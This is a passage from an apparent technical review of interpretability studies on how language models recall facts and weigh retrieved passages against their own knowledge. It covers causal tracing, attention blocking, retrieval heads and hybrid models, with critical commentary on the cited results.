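The early feed-forward blocks add facts about the entity to the hidden state of its last token. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that hidden state and measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten successive early feed-forward blocks to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing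 the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

Next, the last position receives information about what the prompt asks for, here the owner. Its attention heads then extract the matching fact from the entity's hidden state. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the entity in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block. It ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's hidden state, so the heads do more than pass on the most prominent word there.

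By this account, the hidden state of "Australia" would come to contain "Sydney" among many other associations, and the model would extract "Sydney" at position 17 some layers later. The roles of feed-forward and attention blocks may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-style models but finds that in Qwen-based models, factual associations lie more in the attention blocks.

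### Causal tracing

Attention blocking shows where information moves. *Causal tracing*, a form of patching, shows which internal states are enough to bring an answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every internal activation and the probability of "Seattle".
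2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but sets one activation back to its clean value.

The *indirect effect* of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If those probabilities are 0.35 and 0.10, the indirect effect is 0.25.

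Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the entity's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts while the model processes the entity's last token.

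Meng and colleagues reported that the pattern holds under different kinds of noise. However, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, found the results highly sensitive to the type and amount of noise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeats the calculation and also finds the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported, so small differences between traces mean little.

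### Tracing and blocking with the answer in the passage

In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Hitesh Wadhwa and colleagues applied both methods to retrieval-style prompts in Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. For each of 1,209 prompts, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", they had GPT-4 write five 20-word passages, only one of which contained the answer (here, "Dublin"). Four months later, many of the same researchers published a short follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024).

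| Measurement | Llama-2-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the indirect effect at the entity's last token when passages are present, first paper (50 prompts) | about 5-fold | "similar" |
| The same, follow-up | about 10-fold | about 35-fold |
| Loss of answer probability when the last position cannot attend to the entity, no passages | 95% | nearly 60% |
| The same, with passages | under 5% | under 5% |
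| Loss when the last position cannot attend to the answer in the passage | up to 20% | up to 25% |

The two papers disagree about what the figures of 20% and 25% measure. Ghosh and colleagues, in the follow-up, give them as the drops from blocking the entity without retrieval. The first paper gives them as the drops from blocking the answer words in the passage, and an appendix gives 95% and nearly 60% for the entity without retrieval. The first paper is probably right, because the follow-up repeats its numbers under a different description and offers no new measurement to explain the change. If so, retrieval reduces the effect of blocking the entity much more than the follow-up suggests. In Llama-2, blocking the last position's access to the entity causes a nearly total loss without a passage and almost no loss with one.

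Both papers conclude that models take a "shortcut", relying on the passage and making minimal use of internal knowledge. The blocking results show that once the passage contains the answer, the model can produce it without attention from the last position to the entity in the question. But the passages agreed with what the models already knew, so the models had two possible sources for "Dublin", the passage and their own knowledge. If either source is sufficient, blocking one has little effect even when the model normally uses both. Blocking attention to the answer words also left at least 75% of the answer's probability. Some of that may have come from internal knowledge, and some from other tokens that already carried information from "Dublin". Blocking the entity and the answer words together would have helped to separate these possibilities.

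The prompt also discouraged recall with an instruction to complete the sentence "given the context information and not prior knowledge". A model that follows this instruction should rely on the passage, so the result may not carry over to prompts without the instruction.

The drops in the indirect effect are harder to interpret because the first paper corrupted different things in the two conditions. It added noise to only the entity when there were no passages, but to both the entity and the whole passage text when there were. With passages, restoring one clean state at the entity has to overcome noise in about 100 other words, so its effect could shrink even if the state contained the same facts. Corrupting only the entity would not have solved this, since the model could still copy "Dublin" from the passage. A fairer baseline would give the runs without passages an equally long, equally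 noisy passage that doesn't contain the answer.

Monea and colleagues used false passages, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so that the passage and the model's own knowledge led to different answers. They replaced the entity's tokens with meaningless ones instead of adding noise, and restored a token's states in all layers at once. In GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, feed-forward outputs at the entity's last token had a large effect when the model answered from its own knowledge instead of the passage. When the model followed the passage, no single component stood out. A classifier trained on these effects distinguished the two kinds of answer in GPT2-XL with 92.8% accuracy, and its most useful input was the feed-forward effects at the entity's last token.

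This would fit the idea that following a passage involves switching off recall at the entity. But the models could just as well be ignoring passages about entities they learned well in training, with recall stronger for those entities whatever the passage contains. Testing whether the passage itself changes recall requires blocking attention from the entity's tokens to the passage.

### False passages about names and pictures

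In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), Athulith Paraselli, Tianze Hua and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University did this in vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of vectors and process them alongside the word tokens. The passage always came first, as text, followed by the entity, as either a name or a picture, and then the question. A passage about a building, for example, would give its architect, year and country, one of which was false. The prompt asked the model to use both the context and its own knowledge, so unlike the prompt with the Dublin passages, it did not favour one source.

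They built 37,970 conflict pairs about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each model, they kept only the pairs where the model recognised the picture and could state the true fact when nothing contradicted it. This left from 1,088 pairs (about 3%) for Ministral-3-8B to 2,600 (about 7%) for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives the percentage of internal answers for the three kinds of fact they later studied in detail, first with the entity named in text and then with it shown in a picture.

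| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.65 / 24.56 | 2.23 / 83.04 | 5.56 / 37.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.57 / 13.22 | 3.59 / 2.94 | 13.10 / 6.67 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.91 / 77.17 | 88.76 / 98.88 | 25.93 / 74.54 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 59.80 / 74.51 | 91.11 / 98.33 | 37.40 / 84.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.61 / 60.67 | 21.81 / 34.80 | 3.95 / 52.19 |
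| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.95 / 59.94 | 80.88 / 83.39 | 24.24 / 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.37 / 21.56 | 35.17 / 55.51 | 14.52 / 24.45 |

Every model except Gemma-3-27B gave more internal answers with pictures than with names on all three kinds of fact. The most striking gap was in Gemma-3-12B on building locations, where it gave the true country for 5 of 224 pairs when the prompt named the building and for 186 when the prompt showed a picture of it.

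The type of fact seems to matter at least as much as whether the entity is named or pictured. Both Ministral models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B kept to the true country for more than 80% of named buildings, but for birth years no model gave more than 7% internal answers in either format. Paraselli and colleagues summarise the results as a preference for the passage with names and for internal knowledge with pictures, but both halves of that summary are too strong for several models.

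### Blocking the entity from reading the passage

To look for the cause, they intervened in Gemma-3-12B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured the balance between the two answers as a margin:

$$M = \ln P(\text{internal answer}) - \ln P(\text{passage's answer})$$

If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.2 and "Canberra" 0.6, the margin is −1.10, and the passage's answer is ahead.

The first experiment removed the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens, five layers at a time. When the entity was given as a picture, this moved the margin strongly towards the passage's answer, mainly for early layers in Gemma and Qwen and layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. The effect was much smaller for names. The feed-forward blocks therefore supported the internal answer for pictures but hardly at all for names, although without a conflict they support it in both cases.

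One explanation is that the feed-forward blocks' support is always weaker for names, and the passage easily overrides it. The other is that the support starts out strong, but the blocks stop supplying the fact once the entity's tokens attend to the passage. Paraselli and colleagues tested this with two linked interventions.

The first intervention blocks attention from the entity's tokens to the passage in layers 0 to $k$, for increasing values of $k$. In the Canberra example, position 13 could no longer attend to positions 1 to 7, but position 17 still could. The second keeps the block but replaces the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens with those from an ordinary run, where those tokens could attend to the passage. If blocking attention changes the answer through the feed-forward outputs, restoring them should undo the change, but if the attention outputs affect the answer directly,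 the change should remain.

Suppose blocking attention moves the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.25. The log-probability margin of "Sydney" over "Canberra" rises from −1.10 to 0.69, a shift of 1.79. If restoring the feed-forward outputs brings the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.6, the margin falls to −0.88, which is only 0.22 above its original value. The feed-forward blocks would then account for about 88% of the effect.

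For named entities, blocking attention moved all three models strongly towards the internal answer, and restoring the feed-forward outputs largely cancelled the shift. For pictures, neither intervention had much effect. With attention blocked, more than 90% of outputs still matched one of the two answers, so blocking did not simply break the models.

In this experiment, position 17, the last position, could attend to the passage in every layer. Blocking the entity's attention to the passage still shifted the models towards the internal answer, so direct attention from the last position was not enough to give the passage its usual influence. The shift often peaked when the block extended to about the middle layers and then declined slightly, so most of the relevant attention from the entity's tokens happens in the first half of the network.

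Wang and colleagues had also found that this link matters, by blocking attention from the answer tokens to the whole question one stage at a time. Restoring the feed-forward outputs helps show what the link does.

### Does the passage suppress recall or supply the answer?

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the passage suppresses recall in the feed-forward blocks, but their patch alone can't establish this. The restored outputs come from a run in which "Australia" had attended to "Canberra", so they may cancel the shift because they contain the passage's answer rather than because they lack "Sydney". The margin can't distinguish these explanations either, because it rises whether the internal answer gains probability or the passage's answer loses it.

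If the feed-forward blocks at a named entity were supplying the passage's answer, removing their outputs should have pushed the models towards internal knowledge. In the removal experiment, this had little effect, which fits suppression better. However, that experiment removed outputs from five layers at a time, while the patch restored them in every layer, so the experiment could have missed support for the passage's answer that was spread thinly over many layers.

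A more direct test would apply the lens measure of Geva and colleagues to the hidden state of "Australia" at each layer, with and without the block. It would check whether blocking makes "Sydney" more prominent or only makes "Canberra" less prominent.

The trigger for the suppression is also uncertain. The proposed explanation is that attention detects a conflict, but the blocking experiment used only conflicting passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that six models stopped giving a memorized answer in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage preceded the question. Some of those cases may have been refusals like those Yeh and Li observed, in which the model may still have recalled the fact. But if any passage weakens recall, conflict detection is the wrong description. Repeating the blocking experiment with irrelevant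 passages, and with passages that agree with the model, would show whether the suppression depends on conflict.

### Why pictures escape the effect

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. A name is recognisable from the first layers, so its tokens can attend to the matching statement in the passage before the feed-forward blocks have recalled much. The model may need many more layers to turn a picture into something equivalent to a name, and by then recall has happened.

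They tested this by *back-patching*, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. The method comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study of questions that require two facts in sequence. In that study, a model sometimes works out the first fact only after the layers that could have supplied the second, and copying the later state into early layers often corrects the answer. Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's hidden states from the second half of the network in a run without the false passage, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the passage. Internal answers fell close to the rate for named entities in all three models, though in Ministral only when the states came from late layers. From around layer 30, Ministral also gave some answers that matched neither source.

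Earlier research on pictures only partly fits the timing explanation. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 vision-language models and found that 11 recalled facts less accurately from pictures than from names. In the LLaVA models they examined, linear probes could identify the pictured object reliably only from the middle-to-late layers, after the early feed-forward blocks that recall facts. But the same probes worked well from early layers in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models whose results Paraselli and colleagues explain by slow recognition.

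Venhoff and colleagues' late-recognition account also predicts that recall will fail. Here, however, the early feed-forward blocks recall the fact for a picture, and the passage does not prevent this. The two sets of results are compatible if recognising a picture well enough to recall a fact is easier than matching it to a name in the passage. The probes also had an easier task than identifying one particular building, since they only had to distinguish 50 object categories.

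Another experiment also points to matching. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the entity's name in the passage with a picture, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". Internal answers became more common when the question named the entity. Using the same picture in the question reduced them to nearly the usual rate for names, while a different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect. The model should take about as long to recognize the entity in either picture, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. To answer from the passage, the model seems to need an early hidden state for the entity in the question that resembles its counterpart in the passage.

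The timing account also does not easily explain the results with step-by-step reasoning. The models had to write out the entity's name before answering, which placed it in the prompt as text after the passage. If a late start were the whole problem, the new name tokens should have attended to the passage early and restored the effect. But the gap between pictures and names stayed at 27 points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral. It shrank to 16 in Gemma, mostly because internal answers became more common for named entities. The final answer may still have drawn on the picture's tokens, but nobody checked this.

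Gemma-3-27B responded similarly whether the entity was given as a picture or a name. In both cases, blocking the entity tokens from attending to the passage shifted the model towards answers from its own knowledge, and removing the entity's feed-forward outputs in the ordinary run made little difference. The difference between pictures and names in the smaller models is therefore not an unavoidable property of images.

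### An effect on the answer before late fusion

For text, these experiments are the best evidence so far that retrieved passages can change a prediction early and indirectly. In the usual account of fusion, the last position receives support for both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the late layers determine which one the model predicts. But if attention to the passage has already stopped the feed-forward blocks from adding "Sydney" to the hidden state of "Australia", position 17 extracts less support for "Sydney", and the late layers have less conflict to resolve.

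Xu and colleagues could not have detected this with their measurements. They recorded attention from the current token, not from position 13, and applied the logit lens to the current token's hidden state. Suppression at position 13 would become visible at position 17, the last position, only when the fact is extracted there in the middle-to-upper layers. "Sydney" would then start to gain probability in the run without the passage but not in the run with it. $D^l$ would therefore rise late, even though the passage had its decisive effect many layers earlier and at another token.

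This doesn't rule out late fusion. Ministral-3-8B gave its internal answer for 89% of named buildings, so suppression must often be incomplete, and a later step must still select between the sources. Attention heads at the last position that promote the passage's answer or the internal one could do this. The passages were also short, uniform statements that repeated the entity's full name, which makes matching easy. The effect may be weaker with real search results, which refer to entities by pronouns, partial names and descriptions.

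### The passage has to come first

All the prompts in the blocking experiments put the passage before the entity. If the question comes first, the causal mask prevents the entity from attending to the passage in every layer, and the feed-forward layers at "Australia" recall "Sydney" as if there were no passage. Any correction has to happen at later positions.

In a study of prompt order, Ok and Lee gave ten instruction-tuned decoders questions from SQuAD 2.0, each with the right passage and four similar ones that lacked the answer. F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference, was 15.14 points higher when the passages came before the question. This is consistent with the suppression account, but F1 doesn't show whether a mistake came from the model's own knowledge or had another cause. Scores could also be higher because question tokens that attend to the passages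 help the last position find the answer, as they did in the copying experiments of He and colleagues.

The conflict pairs would allow a more precise test. If the passage is placed after a named entity, the model should answer from its own knowledge more often, and blocking attention from the entity to the passage should have no further effect. Repeating the question after the passage should make such answers less frequent again, because the second "Australia" can attend to the passage, unlike the first. This matters for chat systems that search only after the user asks a question, since the retrieved passages then follow the question unless the software repeats it.

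## Which attention heads locate the evidence, and in which layers

Most of the attention curves described so far average over all the heads in a layer, even though those heads can attend to quite different tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Suppose one head in a layer puts 0.90 of its attention weight on the answer, "Canberra", and the other 31 each put 0.01 on it, for an average of 0.038. If every head in another layer puts 0.05 on "Canberra", that layer has the higher average, although none of its heads attends strongly to the answer.

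Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by where their attention fell in 2,000 retrieval prompts. In 78% of heads, nearly all the attention fell on the beginning and end of the prompt. Another 5.37% spread it evenly, and 6% concentrated it on the middle, which contains most of the retrieved text. (A chart in the same paper gives 87.4%, 6.0% and 6.7%. The two sets agree if the chart leaves out the tenth of heads that fit none of the patterns.) More attention to relevant passages went with more correct answers only in the middle-focused heads. An average over a layer's heads therefore comes mostly from heads whose attention to the passages is unrelated to accuracy.

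### Retrieval heads

The best-known way to find the useful heads comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. While the model wrote its answer, they gave a head credit for a token if the head's highest attention weight fell on that same token in the needle. A head's *retrieval score* is the fraction of the needle that it copies in this way:

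$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copied four of them, its score is 0.4.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, in models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a *retrieval head*, and 45% to 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, 12 heads copied at least part of the needle in every test. The correlation in scores was above 0.8 between a base model and its later variants, but below 0.1 between model families. The heads therefore seem to form during the original training, in different places in each family.

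The score leaves out any head that helps to find the evidence without copying it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured attention from the question to the documents that contain the evidence:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in E} A_h(i,j)$$

This score is the average share of attention that the question tokens $q$ give to the evidence tokens $E$, where $A_h(i,j)$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$. It requires labelled evidence but no answer, and it works only if the question comes after the documents.

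In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads that score highest on this measure include 8 of the top 32 copying heads. Chance would give an overlap of one, so the two groups are related but mostly different. Masking the question-to-evidence heads made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while masking the copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because Wu and colleagues used that test to choose the copying heads. The result suggests that the answer depends on heads that act at the question tokens, before the model writes anything.

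Zhang and colleagues also compared ranking passages with selected heads to ranking them with all heads. On questions about long chat histories, the ten passages ranked highest by 16 selected heads included 91.8% of the relevant ones. An earlier method that uses every head reached 85.3%.

### How the active heads change from token to token

Both scores average over many prompts and give one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which heads were copying at each generated token. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random string of letters and digits, which no model could know from training.

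They measured overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 for sets with no heads in common and 1 for identical sets.

| Model | Heads in the model | Active per token (mean ± standard deviation) | Active at least once | Overlap with the next token's heads | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Overlap with the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
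| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 ± 7.7 | 238 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 ± 6.2 | 149 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 ± 10.4 | 415 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 ± 5.5 | 172 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 ± 7.1 | 176 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, an overlap of 0.28 means that if 13 heads are active at one token and 13 at the next, the two groups share about six. Because the active heads change from token to token, a fixed list of 20 heads misses part of the copying.

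Lin and colleagues' data suggest that copying rotates within a stable pool of about 100 heads, although they conclude that the active heads do not come from a slightly larger fixed pool. They base this on the overlap, which keeps falling as the fixed list grows from 20 heads to 100. But the Jaccard similarity between 13 active heads and a list of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, because the two sets together contain at least 100 heads. The measured value for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.124, so about 96% of the heads active at a typical token must be on the list. The same calculation gives at least 90% for the other four models. The 238 heads that were ever active must therefore include many that copied only a few tokens.

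To test whether other heads could replace the active ones, Lin and colleagues ran the model once for each token, noted which heads copied, masked those heads and generated the token again. This hurt Llama-3.1-8B's performance far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. With prompts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they masked 20 active heads per token. Other heads partly compensated. When the researchers masked five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 started copying.

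However, the comparison favours the active heads because the first run already showed which ones copy the right token. The accuracy measure also magnifies small failures, since the model must reproduce the whole string. If each of 20 tokens has a 90% chance of being right, the whole string is right only 12% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also found that the final hidden state predicts which heads will copy at later tokens. The strongest linear pattern had a correlation of 0.93 one token ahead and 0.92 two tokens ahead. They describe this as planning, but the hidden state would also predict that copying heads stay active if it only reflected whether the model is in the middle of copying a string.

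A test on HotpotQA, where answers require several facts, used attention to select parts of the context and showed the model only those parts. With five heads, Llama-3.1-8B had an exact-match score of 45.6% when the heads were chosen afresh each time and 39.8% when they were fixed. With ten heads, the scores were 28.6% and 28.0%. Fixed heads did better by 4.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B, while fresh selection did better by 0.6 to 1.6 points in the remaining models. The turnover in heads is clear in the measurements but has made little practical difference so far.

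Different heads may also suit different parts of a task. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) distinguishes heads that spread attention over every needle in a text from heads that focus on one. Switching off each kind in a four-layer model gave evidence that the first helps produce the final count of needles and the second helps find the next needle.

### The layers where evidence stands out

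Three studies applied question-to-evidence attention layer by layer and built retrieval tools on what they found.

*AttnComp* scored every head in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on LooGLE, a set of questions about long articles in which the evidence sentences are labelled. In all three models, the heads that attended most to the evidence were in the middle layers, and for Llama the paper's tool uses 16 heads from the 14th layer. Even there, 80% of the attention was spread across an average of 39 sentences for questions that a single passage could answer.

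The tool gives Llama 100 documents, ranks them by attention and keeps the best. After some training of the selected heads, it cut the text by a factor of 17 and raised average accuracy on five question sets from 42.3% to 44.2%. Tests with heads from other depths seem at first to confirm that the middle is special:

| Layers before the selected heads | Accuracy, untrained | Compression, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Compression, trained |
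|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.4% | 38× | 41.8% | 7.8× |
| 13 | 44.2% | 6.2× | 44.2% | 17.0× |
| 15 | 40.9% | 19× | 43.7% | 14.9× |
| 23 | 26.2% | 215× | 43.5% | 7.5× |
| 31 | 26.1% | 216× | 41.8% | 5.8× |

The untrained heads at the two deepest settings did little better than the model without any documents, which scored 24.3%. But a compression of 215 leaves less than half a document per question, so this result barely tests whether the heads can rank documents. The tool's stopping rule is the likely cause of the high compression. The tool adds up attention, starting with the share on an instruction at the front of the prompt, and stops when the total reaches a threshold. The instruction contains the first token, which is often an attention sink. If the sink is strong in late layers, the tool stops before it keeps anything. With trained heads, accuracy varied by only 2.4 points between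 depths, so the hidden states after 7 layers and after 31 both contain usable information about relevance.

In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that break down into dependent steps. Finding the population of Chicago at the time of the Great Fire, for example, first requires finding the year of the fire. At each layer, the researchers ranked paragraphs by the highest attention weight they received from any question token, averaged over heads. The layers that ranked the right paragraphs highest were mostly in the second half of the network. Paragraphs for the first step stood out in earlier layers than those for later steps.

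Fu and colleagues take this order as a sign that a model resolves one step before it looks for the next. Word overlap could produce the same order, because the first paragraph usually shares a name with the question, while later ones may instead mention an intermediate answer that the question doesn't state. Adding the intermediate answer to the question would help decide between these explanations. If the later paragraph then stood out in earlier layers, the delay would have come from the missing name.

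Both studies test Mistral-7B, but one finds its best heads in the middle layers and the other finds its best layers mostly in the second half. These ranges can overlap around layers 17 to 20 of 32, but the measures also differ. A layer with a few strong heads can stand out in a map of individual heads and still have a poor average.

*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* studies Qwen3-Embedding-4B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 35, and its recall curve peaks at layer 23. It scores heads by the same average share as Zhang and colleagues, with a linking clue as the evidence. The same eight heads in layer 23 scored highest on 100 examples from one question set and on 250 from another. Using more than eight brought no further gain on one set and lowered recall on two. When the tool expanded its search from the whole previous document instead of the clue, the share of supporting documents it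 found fell by 8 to 18 points. Heat maps for embedding models based on Mistral and Llama also show the strongest heads in the middle-to-late layers.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the heads that do long-range retrieval in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models are almost all in the second half of the layers.

### Is there a matching stage?

These results support part of Xu and colleagues' account, in which the middle layers match the passages to the next token. Across several model families, the heads that best separate evidence from other text are rarely in the early layers. In studies that give exact layers, these heads tend to lie between about 40% and 70% of the way through the network.

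A small minority of heads does the matching, and these heads share their layers with many others that attend to sinks or nearby words. Evidence for different steps of a question can also stand out at different depths. The word "stage" therefore fits less well, because it suggests that a block of layers does the matching together and then stops.

The measurements also start from different positions. Xu and colleagues recorded attention from the current token, but the three tools record it from the question. A question token could match the evidence in layer 14, and the last position could use the result to find the answer around layer 23. That would fit He and colleagues' copying experiments, in which the question's attention to a name mainly helped the last position locate it. Plotting both kinds of attention for the same heads and prompts would show whether question tokens attend to the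 evidence in earlier layers than the last position does.

The embedding model has the same middle-to-late peak, even though it doesn't generate answers. Matching in those layers therefore may not be preparation for a later step that combines the evidence with internal knowledge. However, the pattern could be left over from a language model that developers used to build the embedding model.

### Models in which only some layers have attention

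Hybrid models replace most attention blocks with *state-space layers*, which carry a fixed-size running summary from one token to the next. These layers reduce the compute needed for long prompts but make exact recall harder. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested three such models on the needle task.

| Model | Layers | Layers with attention | Heads per attention layer |
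|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 26 | 3, 6, 9 … 24 | 10 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 38 | 3, 6, 9 … 36 | 16 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 32 |

All three models scored 0% when the output of every attention head was set to zero, even if the prompt repeated the text and the question. The paper reports in one place that Jamba kept near-perfect retrieval with only the five most sharply focused heads in each attention layer, about 15%, but in another that accuracy dropped to zero at six heads. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Jamba lost 6 points with only five heads per attention layer and about 42 with no attention.

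Michalak and Abreu conclude that only attention performs retrieval in these models. The needle results support this for exact copying. But removing attention also lowers the MMLU score by 42 points, which suggests wider damage, so a score of zero does not prove that the state-space layers carry no information from the passage.

Jamba has attention weights only in layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, so an attention curve for it would have four points and could peak only at one of those layers. A line drawn between the points would cover layers that have no attention weights. In the RecurrentGemma models, attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, so a passage further away receives no attention, however relevant it is. Information can also move between positions through the state-space layers, which an attention curve cannot show.

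Jamba's layout offers a test of late fusion. Layers 29 to 32 have no attention, so the last position cannot shift its attention from the passage to the prefix in those layers. If the difference between runs with and without the passage still grew there, the growth would have to come from the state-space and feed-forward blocks.

### Finding the evidence and using it

A head that attends strongly to the right passage can distinguish it from the others, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on that head. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50. Masking random heads had much less effect. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. Masking them made little difference when the model answered exam, arithmetic and multi-step questions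 without writing out its reasoning, presumably because those answers came from internal knowledge.

Shi and colleagues changed where heads attend instead of switching them off. Pointing the middle-focused heads of Llama-3.1-8B at irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, and concentrating them on relevant ones raised it. Focusing the other kinds of head on relevant passages made the answers worse. More attention to the evidence therefore helps only in heads whose outputs the rest of the network can use. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) also reports signs that retrieval depends on more than the heads. Models with fewer, wider heads retrieved better from long prompts, even when the weights inside the attention blocks stayed frozen during further training on long texts.

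Michalak and Abreu's most detailed experiment separates finding a sentence from copying it. They altered attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or at both stages. The scores are percentages of the maximum, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

| While processing the prompt | Generation: normal attention | Generation: needle hidden | Generation: only the needle visible | Generation: needle visible with equal weights |
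|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 50.3 | 3.7 | 85.7 | 3.7 |
| Needle hidden | 63.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| No attention | 68.8 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

The model had to attend to the needle while it wrote the answer but, at least for this short quotation, not while it processed the prompt. Hiding everything except the needle during generation gave the best score, which suggests that the other text had distracted the model. But spreading attention equally over the needle's tokens was as harmful as hiding the needle. The original weights peaked sharply on the token that the model should copy next, so it was not enough for a head to attend to the right sentence.

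A head can locate the right evidence even when the model's output is wrong, as in the experiments of Gollapudi and colleagues. The copying score misses such cases because it credits a head only when the model outputs the token the head attends to.

These tests provide little evidence about how retrieved text competes with a model's own knowledge, because most were designed to exclude that knowledge. Wu and colleagues checked that their models could not answer without the needle, and Lin and colleagues used random strings. A retrieval head that copies "Canberra" to the last position adds support for that answer, but a prompt about a magic word brings up no competing answer, such as "Sydney", for it to outweigh.

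## Conflicts between passage and memory: attention heads, late feed-forward blocks and hallucination

When a passage supports the answer "Canberra" but the model's weights favour "Sydney", both answers can gain support inside the network before one becomes stronger. Some researchers trace the outcome to a small number of attention heads in the second half of the layers. Others think late feed-forward blocks are the cause when a model fails to use a correct passage.

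### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. They used only countries whose capital the model could already name, and mostly analysed GPT-J and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

They first set the outputs of five successive blocks to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing early feed-forward blocks strongly affected the answer's probability, but removing late ones had little or no effect. At the last position, the middle and late attention blocks mattered most. The final answer was also the logit lens's top word much more often for attention outputs than for feed-forward outputs, mainly from layer 24 on.

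They then blocked the last position's attention to different parts of the prompt. When the model had answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the true one more likely, as expected. But blocking attention to the country's name in the passage made the true capital less likely. Attention to a passage can therefore bring in internal knowledge. In the Canberra example, the hidden state of "Australia" at position 6 may contain "Sydney", and position 17 can extract it from there. This is counted as attention to the retrieved text, so a high attention share doesn't prove that the model is using what the passage states.

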